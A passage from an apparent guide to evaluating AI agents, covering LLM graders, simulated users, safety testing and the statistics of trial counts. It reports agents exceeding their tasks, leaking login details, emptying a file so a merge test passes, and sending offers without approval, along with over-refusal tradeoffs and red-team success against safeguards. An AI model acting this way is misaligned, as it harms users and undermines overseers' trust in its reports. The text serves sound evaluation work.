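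Graders may also favour products from the company that made them. In the study by Bodhwani and colleagues, this bias was about 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. A second grader from another company can help reveal it. Some graders are also too generous or too strict overall. On a five-point scale, the grader in *PsychoSafe* scored psychological grounding 0.56 points higher than one human rater did and 0.94 points higher than another. Other studies have found that models mark essays lower than people do.

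Automatic graders' bias toward longer answers may be a smaller problem than it was. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of their 21 graders, though they tried only one form of question. A small bias can still matter if the two policy versions being compared write answers of different lengths. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a simulated example in which a new version writes shorter and better answers, but the grader's length bias cancels the improvement and the versions appear to tie. In this simulation, human scores for 15 answers from each version are enough to expose the error.

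A team can use such a sample to correct the grader's average. The simplest formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, is

corrected average = grader's average on all items − average of (grader's score − human score) on the sample

If the grader in the table accepts 91% of 2,000 further replies, subtracting the correction of one percentage point gives an estimate that 90% are acceptable. The grader's average was nearly right because its errors almost cancelled out, even though it missed six of the ten unacceptable replies. The shop could use this grader to estimate how many replies are acceptable, but should not rely on it to block bad ones.

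The correction works only if the human-graded sample is random. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction can become unstable when the sample is small, and one correction may not suit two models if the grader makes different errors on each. Each model should therefore have its own human-graded sample.

### Validating a stand-in

A shop that wants to use simulated customers and an automatic grader could validate them as follows:

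1. Decide what the stand-ins are for, and set a tolerance before seeing any results. For example, the simulated success rate must be within ten percentage points of the real one for every type of claim and every main group of customers.
2. Have real customers complete a smaller set of the same tasks, including easy and hard ones from each type of claim. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend this instead of repeating every simulated task with people.
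3. Have at least two clerks grade a random sample of conversations from each version without knowing which version produced them. Calculate their agreement with each other, then the grader's agreement with them, for each criterion.
4. Compare the success rates, the causes of failure and the order in which people and stand-ins rank the versions.
5. Plant some faults, such as a simulated customer who accepts the wrong amount or a reply that promises a refund nobody has paid, and see whether the checks catch them.
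6. Repeat the comparison when the agent changes substantially, or when the shop changes the simulator, the grader or their instructions.

The tolerance has to suit the sample size. If 80 of 100 customers succeed, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 8 percentage points either way, so 100 customers are too few to confirm a match to within 5 points.

The last step matters because a new agent may make mistakes that the grader has never judged before. If a team keeps adjusting the agent to raise its simulated score, it may also end up with an agent that works well only with the simulator, so it should set aside some human conversations for the final comparison.

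### When a stand-in is good enough

Simulated users and automatic graders are best at catching large drops in quality between versions. Bodhwani and colleagues used simulated customers and an automatic grader to rank 25 agents, and the ranking closely matched the one from τ²-bench's own checks (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). The grader also separated deliberately damaged agents from working ones without error. But when two agents' true success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, the grader picked the worse agent 31% of the time (confidence interval 12% to 50%), compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart.

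The shop could therefore run simulated conversations after every change and stop any version whose score falls from 80% to 60%. If two versions score 80% and 82%, it should test both with real customers or choose the cheaper one. Using several simulators makes a result less likely to depend on one model's quirks, but they may all be too cooperative in the same way. Only a test with people can support the shop's claim that 90% of first-time customers can correct a wrong order number.

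## Measuring safety

Safety testing begins with a list of the harms that could occur in use. For each harm, testers record who gets hurt, how badly, and whether the cause is a malicious user, an innocent mistake or the policy's own action. The cause affects the choice of test. For example, scripted fraud attempts can reveal whether a refund agent pays the wrong person, but not whether it damages other records while handling an honest claim.

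### From a list of harms to tests

Part of the shop's list might look like this:

| Harm | Who gets hurt, and how badly | Cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a refund on a stranger's order. | The shop loses money, usually a small sum. | Malicious user | Make scripted attempts and count the payments. |
| The agent reveals a customer's address. | The customer, who could be hiding from a violent ex-partner. | Malicious user | Ask for addresses without any right to them, and search the replies. |
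| A customer mistypes an order number and cancels the wrong order. | The customer waits for goods that never arrive. | Innocent mistake | Give test customers two similar order numbers and count wrong cancellations. |
| While refunding one item, the agent cancels the rest of the order. | The customer, as above. | Policy's own action | Run ordinary claims and compare the order record before and after. |
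| A customer says that debt has made them suicidal, and the agent carries on about the refund. | The customer could die. | Policy's own action | Run scenarios that clinicians have written. |

Published lists of harms can remind testers of what to check, but they are too general to use alone. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five benchmarks into an early standard test covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Cancelling the rest of someone's order is in none of those categories. The shop would find that harm sooner by reading its complaints and asking clerks what goes wrong now.

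To test for the harm in a row, the tester needs a situation that could produce it, an event to look for, and a count of the opportunities for it to happen. For the address row, the tester can fill a copy of the order database with invented addresses, have callers ask for ones that aren't theirs, and search every reply for those addresses. The result is the number of conversations that revealed an address, divided by the number in which someone tried to get one. The shop should repeat the test in every language its customers use, since *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that a model's safety depends partly on the language.

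The row about the suicidal customer is harder because the right reply depends on what the customer has said so far. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots treat teenagers in distress, handles this with branching scenarios written by clinicians. A language model plays the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, adapting each message to the chatbot's last reply. When the chatbot suggests a source of help, the teenager accepts in one version of the scenario and declines in another. When the chatbot refuses a request, the teenager may accept the refusal or push back, which shows whether the chatbot keeps refusing under pressure.

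A test conversation can reach the branch where a teenager declines help only if the chatbot first offers it. A chatbot that rarely offers help will have few conversations on that branch, and they may be the easy ones. Testers therefore need to report how often each chatbot reached the branching point as well as how it behaved afterwards.

### Refusal and over-refusal

The simplest safety measure for a conversational policy is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines. A policy that refuses everything would score 100%, so testers also measure the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless but similar requests it declines. *FORTRESS* (2025), which covers weapons, terrorism and serious crime, pairs each harmful prompt with a benign one.

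Such tests can become too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes 450 prompts, including harmless questions that sound dangerous and similar questions that are unsafe. The page now lists the test as saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models from each other.

When harmful requests are rare, a change in the refusal rate for harmless requests affects many more conversations than the same change in the rate for harmful ones. Suppose 20 of the shop's next 10,000 conversations contain a harmful request. One version of the agent refuses 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and another refuses 95% and 4%. The more cautious version stops one more harmful request and turns away about 300 more honest customers. It is the worse choice if the extra request it stops was for a £20 refund, but possibly the better one if the request was for a frightened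 customer's address.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced the Safety Index, which combines the two rates into one score (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index draws on five tests. Four of them, FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA, come from public evaluations. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model still refuses when someone uses common techniques to get round its safeguards.

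The index is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. Refusing harmful requests gets more weight because the index focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns, such as chemical and biological weapons.

The kind of mean matters in any combined score like this. If refusals made up two thirds of an ordinary average, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100. With a weighted harmonic mean, which is zero whenever either part is zero, it would score 0. Anyone choosing a model should therefore look at both rates as well as the combined score.

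The index omits many risks, mostly on purpose. Artificial Analysis published it alongside a list of risks in five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias. The first version leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. It also leaves malicious tool calls for later, so it provides little information about agents.

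The index also tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety filters. This reflects what a determined attacker could do with each kind, but the score may understate the safety of a product that puts filters around an open-weight model. The index could help the shop rule out a model that readily assists with serious crimes. But a model with a perfect score might still cancel the wrong order or read out a stranger's address.

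### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

A refusal count treats a bare "no" the same as a reply that explains the danger and suggests a safe alternative, and a vague answer the same as working instructions. It also encourages developers to train models to guess users' intentions, which users can disguise.

OpenAI's o3 had this weakness. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave it two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

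The method they developed for GPT-5, called safe-completion training, judges the reply. During reinforcement learning, each reply to a safety-related prompt receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A detailed reply that seriously breaks OpenAI's content rules has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because its helpfulness score is low. A refusal that offers a useful alternative earns more.

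In their evaluation, Yuan and colleagues scored safety and helpfulness separately. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's users and generated four replies to each. A language model labelled every reply safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 (no value) to 4 (a full answer). It also sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use, meaning the request could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. GPT-5's reasoning version was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Its safe replies were also more helpful for all three kinds of prompt.

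Human reviewers then compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's rules. A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risks, and an automatic grader rated how harmful each unsafe reply was:

| | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that human reviewers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful | 32% | 56% |
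| Unsafe replies on biological risks that were moderately or highly harmful | 42.7% | 14.7% |

The last row gives the share of each model's unsafe replies that were moderately or highly harmful. Multiplying it by the model's rate of unsafe replies gives how often the model produced such harmful replies. Out of 100 unsafe replies from each model, about 43 of o3's and 15 of GPT-5's would be moderately or highly harmful, but a count of refusals would not show this difference.

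GPT-5 differed from o3 in much more than its safety training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the method. Yuan and colleagues provide better evidence from two smaller models, which they trained to differ only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests. Reviewers rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%.

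The helpfulness ratings need careful interpretation because they cover only safe replies, so each model's average comes from a different set. Much of the gain on malicious prompts came from better refusals, since a refusal with safety advice scores 2 and a bare one scores 1. Both models are now old, and OpenAI was testing its own products. The human reviewers are a partial check on OpenAI's possible bias, because they applied their own standards and still favoured GPT-5.

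### Changing the intent and nothing else

Comparing replies to benign and malicious prompts can also mislead if the prompts differ in ways other than intent. Malicious prompts may be more technical, for example, so a model that seems to respond to intent may be responding to difficulty. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with 115 sets of matched prompts. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version.

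The shop could write such a set about sending a refund to a new bank card. In the benign version, the customer has passed the identity check and says the old card has expired. In the dual-use version, someone asks for the change without giving a reason or proving who they are. In the malicious version, the person mentions that the order belongs to an ex-partner. The agent should help fully with the first request, ask for proof of identity on the second and refuse the third.

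Uppaal and colleagues report two safety scores. Mean Safety is the share of all replies that are safe. Triplet Safety is the share of sets in which the model is safe on all three versions:

Triplet Safety = average over sets of (S_benign × S_dual-use × S_malicious)

where each S is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one. A model that is safe on 80% of each version has a Mean Safety of 80%, but its Triplet Safety could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. It is 80% if all the failures fall in the same sets, and 40% if no set contains more than one. Among the 20 models tested, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar Mean Safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher Triplet Safety.

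The models were also sensitive to wording. On average, they replied safely to all five phrasings of a dual-use request in 53% of cases and unsafely to all five in 21%. In the other 25%, the safety of the reply depended on the phrasing. A tester who tries only one phrasing of each request could therefore get a different result with another.

When a model stayed on the risky topic but kept its answer general, 58% of the replies to dual-use prompts were unsafe, compared with 52% when it answered directly. When it turned the request into a safer task and helped with that, only 19% were unsafe. The high rate for general answers challenges safe-completion training, which encourages them where details would be dangerous. But the models chose how to respond, and they may have given general answers to the riskiest prompts. Testing whether generality itself makes answers less safe would require comparing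 each type of answer on the same prompts.

Uppaal and colleagues also examined why models gave unsafe replies to dual-use prompts. They showed each model the prompt again and asked whether it called for a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal. Some models often chose a full answer, so they had failed to recognise the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although its original reply had been unsafe. These faults need different fixes, but the overall rate of unsafe replies can't distinguish them.

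All these scores depend on an automatic grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. On a scale from 0 to 3, it rated the harm in replies to dual-use prompts 0.71 points lower than people did, so the true rates of unsafe replies may be higher. People checked only one model's replies, to 120 prompts, so small differences between models are unreliable.

### Simulated users in crisis

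Testing single replies can't reveal harm that builds up over a conversation. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a test with more than 50,000 simulated conversations. In these, 157 simulated users with signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania talked to 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automatic graders checked the replies for 14 behaviours that over 30 clinical experts helped define. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest are more exploratory.

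Recent models did much better than older ones in obvious crises. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Recent models did less well when the user presented the crisis as a task. They would still write fiction about suicide when details suggested it was about the user, and a few helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that a reply may urge the user to seek support and also supply the harmful text. A test that checks only for a helpline number would pass that reply. Testers should score the supportive and harmful parts separately, so that the support does not cancel out the harm.

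OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare their chatbot apps with their application programming interfaces (APIs), which other software uses to access the models. Most outside testers use the APIs, but most of the public uses the apps. The apps were not generally safer than the APIs, apart from showing banners that point to sources of help. This makes API tests more credible for these behaviours, but it doesn't show that API tests are enough for a product with its own filters and instructions.

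The improvement over time is well supported for models accessed through an API, because the same simulated users talked to old and new models. The older models were by then available only through an API, so Transluce could not test them in the form most of the public had used. The percentages do not estimate how often real conversations go wrong, because many of the simulated users represented difficult cases. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations, which helped make the simulated users more realistic. The companies' help with tests of their own products raises a question of independence, but Transluce published the transcripts and a template of the legal agreements.

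### Counting what an agent does

An agent with tools can cause harm without saying anything wrong. *LITMUS* (2026), a test of agents on real operating systems, found widespread mismatches between what agents said and what they did. Testers should therefore count harmful actions from records of the agent's activity:

- *Rule violations.* The tester turns each written rule into a check on the log. For the rule "confirm identity before paying", a program looks for payments with no successful identity check before them. These counts give the compliance rate, which feeds into completion under policy.
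- *Irreversible actions.* Before the test, the shop lists the actions nobody can undo, such as sending an email or permanently deleting a record. The program counts each one that the task didn't require or that lacked the necessary approval.
- *Side effects.* The tester copies the shop's records before the task and compares them with the records afterwards. Any change that the task didn't call for is a side effect.

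An agent can read private data without changing anything, so comparing records isn't enough. In one example from *SNARE* (2026), all four agents leaked login details for the live system when asked to move an old database to a new format. Only a log of what the agent opened and sent would reveal this.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how often agents can complete a task and still cause harm. In one task, an agent had to merge two files with a script that wouldn't add the same content again if run twice. One agent met that requirement by emptying the second file, which it hadn't been asked to change. The merged file passed its test, but a separate test for damage detected the loss. Across 150 tasks, leading agents completed 95% on average, but only 37% without causing the specific harm being tested for.

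That 37% doesn't describe ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues built the benchmark by having a language model repeatedly make small wording changes to coding tasks until an agent both completed the task and caused damage. They kept 1,046 such cases and chose the best 150. The result is still informative, because the agents in the final test were stronger than the models used in the search and many made the same mistakes. *SNARE* found unauthorised actions in about 20% of harmless tasks, but it also used scenarios designed to tempt agents. The shop would need to sample its ordinary claims to estimate its own rate.

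The instructions in a test can also hide the problem. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do. It exceeded its task 17.1% of the time without that statement and never with it. If the shop's test cases read "refund the lamp and change nothing else", they will measure whether the agent obeys an instruction that few customers write. The surrounding software matters too. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the same study covered about 7,500 runs, and agents exceeded their task substantially less often in a framework that asks before continuing than in ones that allow more freedom.

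### Contacts and forces

For a robot, the log contains positions, contacts and forces. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks safety before, during and after each task, and reports it separately from success. During the task, it checks for unsafe contacts, unsafe paths and entry into forbidden areas. Afterwards, it checks for hazards the robot has left behind, such as an unstable object. A sorting arm could place a part in the right bin and still fail either of these checks.

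Testers can use a force limit to decide whether a contact passes or fails. The right limit depends on what the robot arm touches, since a force that is harmless to a metal part could break a finger. Testers should record each contact's peak force and duration, because a dangerous blow can have a low average force. For example, a 150-newton contact lasting 2 milliseconds averages only 30 newtons over 10 milliseconds.

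Safety measurements from simulators can be inaccurate or incomplete. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) warns that its simulator calculates contact once per time step, which smooths out short impacts, so some of its force readings may be inaccurate. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe. *SafeCasa* (2026) shows unsafe behaviour that is visible on video but absent from the simulator's safety signals.

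Another approach is to estimate the damage itself. *OopsieVerse* (2026) simulates damage to the robot's surroundings and reports how often a robot completes a task with and without causing damage. NVIDIA's GR00T policy often caused damage even on tasks where it had a high completion rate. Damage is a better guide to severity than the number of contacts, because brushing against a cushion and knocking over a glass each count as one contact.

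### Weighting harms by severity

A plain count of incidents treats a late refund and a leaked address as equal. Severity weighting multiplies the number of incidents at each level by a weight and adds the results:

weighted harm = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃

Suppose the shop gives minor harms a weight of 1, moderate harms 10 and severe harms 100, then tests two versions of its agent on 10,000 ordinary claims each:

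| | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Incidents | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 100 | 10 | 0 | 110 | 200 |
| Version B | 30 | 5 | 2 | 37 | 280 |

Version B has a third as many incidents but more weighted harm. That ranking depends on the weights, which are a judgement about how many minor harms are as bad as one severe harm. If a severe harm has weight w, B's total is 80 + 2w, so B is worse only if w is above 60. Reporting this threshold lets people who disagree about the weights see whether their disagreement changes the ranking. Two severe incidents are also too few to rely on, since another 10,000 claims might produce none or five.

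Severe harms still need their own limit, which blocks any version that exceeds it, because enough small improvements can outweigh a severe harm in the weighted total. Weighted harm is more useful for comparing versions that already meet that limit. The shop should set the severity levels in advance, as it does its pass bars.

### What red teaming is for

The harm list covers only what its writers thought of. Red teaming can uncover other harms, which the team then adds to the list and tests for after every change. Red teaming also shows whether safeguards hold up against someone trying to defeat them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does both on a large scale, drawing attacks for its benchmarks from public competitions.

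Whether a model's safeguards hold in testing depends on how much effort the attackers make. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that the safeguards of two leading models held under its test conditions, while those of two others were broken for under $300 each. The first two might also have failed against attackers with a bigger budget.

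A low success rate per attempt may offer little protection against a persistent attacker. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse. If each attempt independently had that chance, someone who made 50 would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

A red team's success rate, like Sparrow's 8% violation rate, doesn't show how often ordinary users will be harmed. When a red team doesn't find a failure, the failure may be rare, or the team may have looked in the wrong places.

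## Working out how many trials are needed

The number of trials needed depends on the question, which differs for usefulness, usability and safety. Usefulness is usually measured as an average, such as the share of claims an agent settles correctly, and a few hundred varied tasks give a fair estimate. Usability tests involve far fewer people, who may differ greatly from each other, so it is hard to judge how far their results apply to other people. Safety often concerns events so rare that a test may not contain any, and showing that their rate is very low can take thousands of trials.

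### The uncertainty in an average

Suppose an agent completes 82% of 500 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of the work it will face, the 95% confidence interval for its true completion rate is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of tasks. With these numbers the interval is 82% plus or minus 3.4 points. Because n is under a square root, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many tasks. The formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives an interval of no width at all.

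It also counts each task as a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong if the tasks share a source, such as ten versions of one claim with the names and amounts changed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction, which made the interval three times as wide on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems that come from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one sample of problems to the next. When they came from only ten templates, the figure was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. A textbook formula gives the approximate number of independent tasks that a set is worth:

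n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks from each source, and ρ measures how alike the results are within a source, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so 100 problems in groups of ten gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. For SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are software projects, ρ was about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. A team can estimate ρ from earlier results before deciding whether to write more versions of old tasks or look for new ones.

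Automatic graders add uncertainty that more tasks can't remove, because the same grader marks them all. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been, because they ignored uncertainty from the choice of grader and the wording of its prompt. The correct confidence intervals were therefore two to three times as wide.

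### Repeating the same task

Running 50 tasks ten times each produces 500 results, but they are much weaker evidence than 500 different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. If each of n tasks gets K runs, the variance of the average score is

(variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n

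Extra runs of each task shrink only the second term. In an example from Miller, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, which makes the variance between tasks 1/12 and the variance between runs 1/6. Running 500 tasks once each gives an interval of plus or minus 4.4 points. Running 50 tasks ten times each uses the same number of runs but gives plus or minus 8.8 points, the same as running 125 different tasks once each. Even unlimited runs of the 50 tasks would leave the interval at plus or minus 8 points. Milletarì and Kundu also point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

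Repeats are still worth having because a single run can mislead. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may therefore be noise.

Repeats also measure reliability. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the same formula but warns that real results often depart from it. One reason is that failures cluster on the harder tasks.

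*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) shows how far pass rates can depart from those expected if all tasks were equally hard. The benchmark has an agent spend a simulated workday as an employee, with language models playing its colleagues. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run. If every task had been equally hard, then over three runs it would have passed about 32% of tasks every time and 97% at least once. The actual figures were 50.0% and 84.0%.

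So the single-run rate can't replace repeated runs, and 50% is still poor for work that nobody can undo. In one task, the agent managed a television schedule and had to get the sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a new slot. It did so in one run, but in the other two it sent the offer first. Counting the task as a success because one of three attempts succeeded would overlook the two runs in which the advertiser received an unapproved offer.

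### Comparing two policies

Two policies should face the same tasks, because the comparison then depends only on the tasks where their results differ. Suppose an old policy and a new one each attempt the same 500 tasks:

| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy succeeds | 400 | 10 | 410 |
| Old policy fails | 25 | 65 | 90 |
| Total | 425 | 75 | 500 |

The success rates are 82% and 85%. If the policies had attempted different sets of 500 tasks, the difference would be 3 points plus or minus 4.6, which could easily be chance. In the paired comparison, 465 tasks favour neither policy, and the other 35 split 25 to 10. With b tasks that only the new policy passes and c that only the old one passes, the interval is

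(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

or 3 points plus or minus 2.3. McNemar's test, which asks how often a fair coin would split 35 tosses at least this unevenly, gives about 1.7%. The new policy is probably better, and the pairing cost nothing.

Pairing and repetition work well together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers a programming test with 164 questions, on which two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over several answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

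To plan a comparison, a team needs to guess d, the share of tasks on which the two policies will get different results, and choose δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. For one pass-or-fail run per task, Miller's planning formula simplifies to approximately

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

where 7.85 corresponds to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If the policies disagree on 7% of tasks, detecting 3 points takes about 600 tasks. Without pairing, it would take about 2,400 for each policy.

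### Showing that a new policy is no worse

Often the new policy is cheaper or faster, and the team only wants to know that it isn't much worse. A non-significant difference doesn't establish that, since a small test would find no significant difference between almost any two policies. Non-inferiority testing instead assumes that the new policy is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a short recipe, which is to set a margin (the largest acceptable loss) before the test, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above minus that margin.

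Suppose the cheaper policy scores 81% against the old one's 82%, and they again disagree on 35 of 500 tasks. The interval for the difference runs from −3.3 to +1.3 points. The cheaper policy passes with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 2, even though the test has not shown it to be worse. If the two were truly equal, the team would need about 1,400 tasks for a good chance of passing with the 2-point margin.

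The margin depends on a judgement about how large a difference matters, and it can be wide. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The trial allowed a margin of 8 points, but the difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so a much tighter margin would have led to the same conclusion. Losses within the margin can also add up. If each of five updates is allowed to be 2 points worse than the last, the policy could lose nearly 10 points without failing a test. Comparing every update with the original version prevents this.

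### Stopping robot trials early

Robot trials take a person's time and wear out equipment, so robot tests often have only 10 to 60 trials, which is too few to conclude much from. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) ran two policies 50 times each in simulation, from the same starting positions, on the task of putting two mugs on two plates. One policy succeeded every time and the other 45 times. If the policies were equally good, all five trials in which they differed would still favour the same policy about 6% of the time. In all five failures, the mugs were resting on their plates, within 4 millimetres of the benchmark's limit for success, so more trials would have made the difference look more certain but no more meaningful.

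Checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as the difference is significant can save trials, but it produces too many false findings. Each check is another opportunity for a significant difference to appear by chance. With five evenly spaced checks, the risk of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%.

Mensah and Kress-Gazit point to a method that avoids this problem. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running total of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by

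1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

Scores run from 0 to 1. The method weights each pair of scores by ξ, also between 0 and 1, which it chooses using only earlier trials. With ξ at 0.5, a win for the new policy multiplies the evidence by 1.5, a loss halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The test stops when the evidence reaches 20, which would take eight straight wins. If the new policy is no better, the evidence does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore check the result after every trial without raising the risk of a false finding above 5%.

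Snyder and colleagues applied stopping rules to existing data on five simulated and five real tasks. They compared a policy pretrained on many tasks with one trained from scratch on a single task:

| | Fixed plan | Stopping rule, success or failure only | Stopping rule, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real trials | 500 | 376 | 286 |

The middle column uses the group's earlier method from *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). Partial credit helps because two failed attempts can differ in how much of the task they completed. It also changes what the test measures, since a policy can finish more steps without finishing more tasks. An older stopping rule did slightly better on the real robots, with 260 trials, so most of the saving comes from stopping early and using finer scores, whichever rule the team picks. All these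 rules assume independent trials, which is wrong if, for example, a gripper wears down during the day. A test that stops after 30 trials because one policy is clearly more capable provides very little evidence about rare accidents.

### What a small group of people can establish

Five people are enough to find a common fault, but showing that at least 90% of users can complete a task takes more people. If the true success rate were only 90%, the chance that n people would all succeed would be 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 29. So if 29 out of 29 people succeed, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%. Allowing for one failure raises the number of people needed to 46, and allowing for two raises it to 61.

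A good system can easily fail such a test. If the true success rate is 95%, the chance that 29 people in a row complete the task is only 23%. The team would need about 180 people for an 80% chance of passing. Testing that many people after every change is impractical, so it makes sense to save the large test for the version intended for release.

These figures apply to one population. If the 29 people include four writing in a second language, the result provides almost no evidence about that group, and a claim about second-language users requires a separate sample of them.

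Comparing users' opinions also requires large samples. If each group had 17 people, as in the driving study by Zhu and colleagues, and scores on the System Usability Scale had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the group means would extend about 10 points either way.

### When no failure appears

For a rare harm, the typical result is zero failures, and the ordinary formula gives no useful interval. The rule of three does. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is down to 5%:

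(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a policy completes 500 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6%. At 100,000 uses a month, that result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 600 failures a month. A single failure in the 500 trials would raise the bound to about 0.95%.

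The calculation's most important assumption is that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose 5% of users write in a language that the test left out, and the policy fails them every time. All 500 trials could pass while the policy fails 5,000 people a month. Attackers deliberately break the assumption by looking for cases the test missed.

Related test cases weaken the bound too. If the 500 trials are ten versions each of 50 scripts, and the versions of a script always turn out alike, there are effectively only 50 trials and the bound is 6%. Missed failures also weaken it. If the grader catches only four failures in ten, the bound becomes 3 / (0.4 × 500), or 1.5%. The result applies only to the system as tested, so changing the model or its instructions means starting the count again.

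### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

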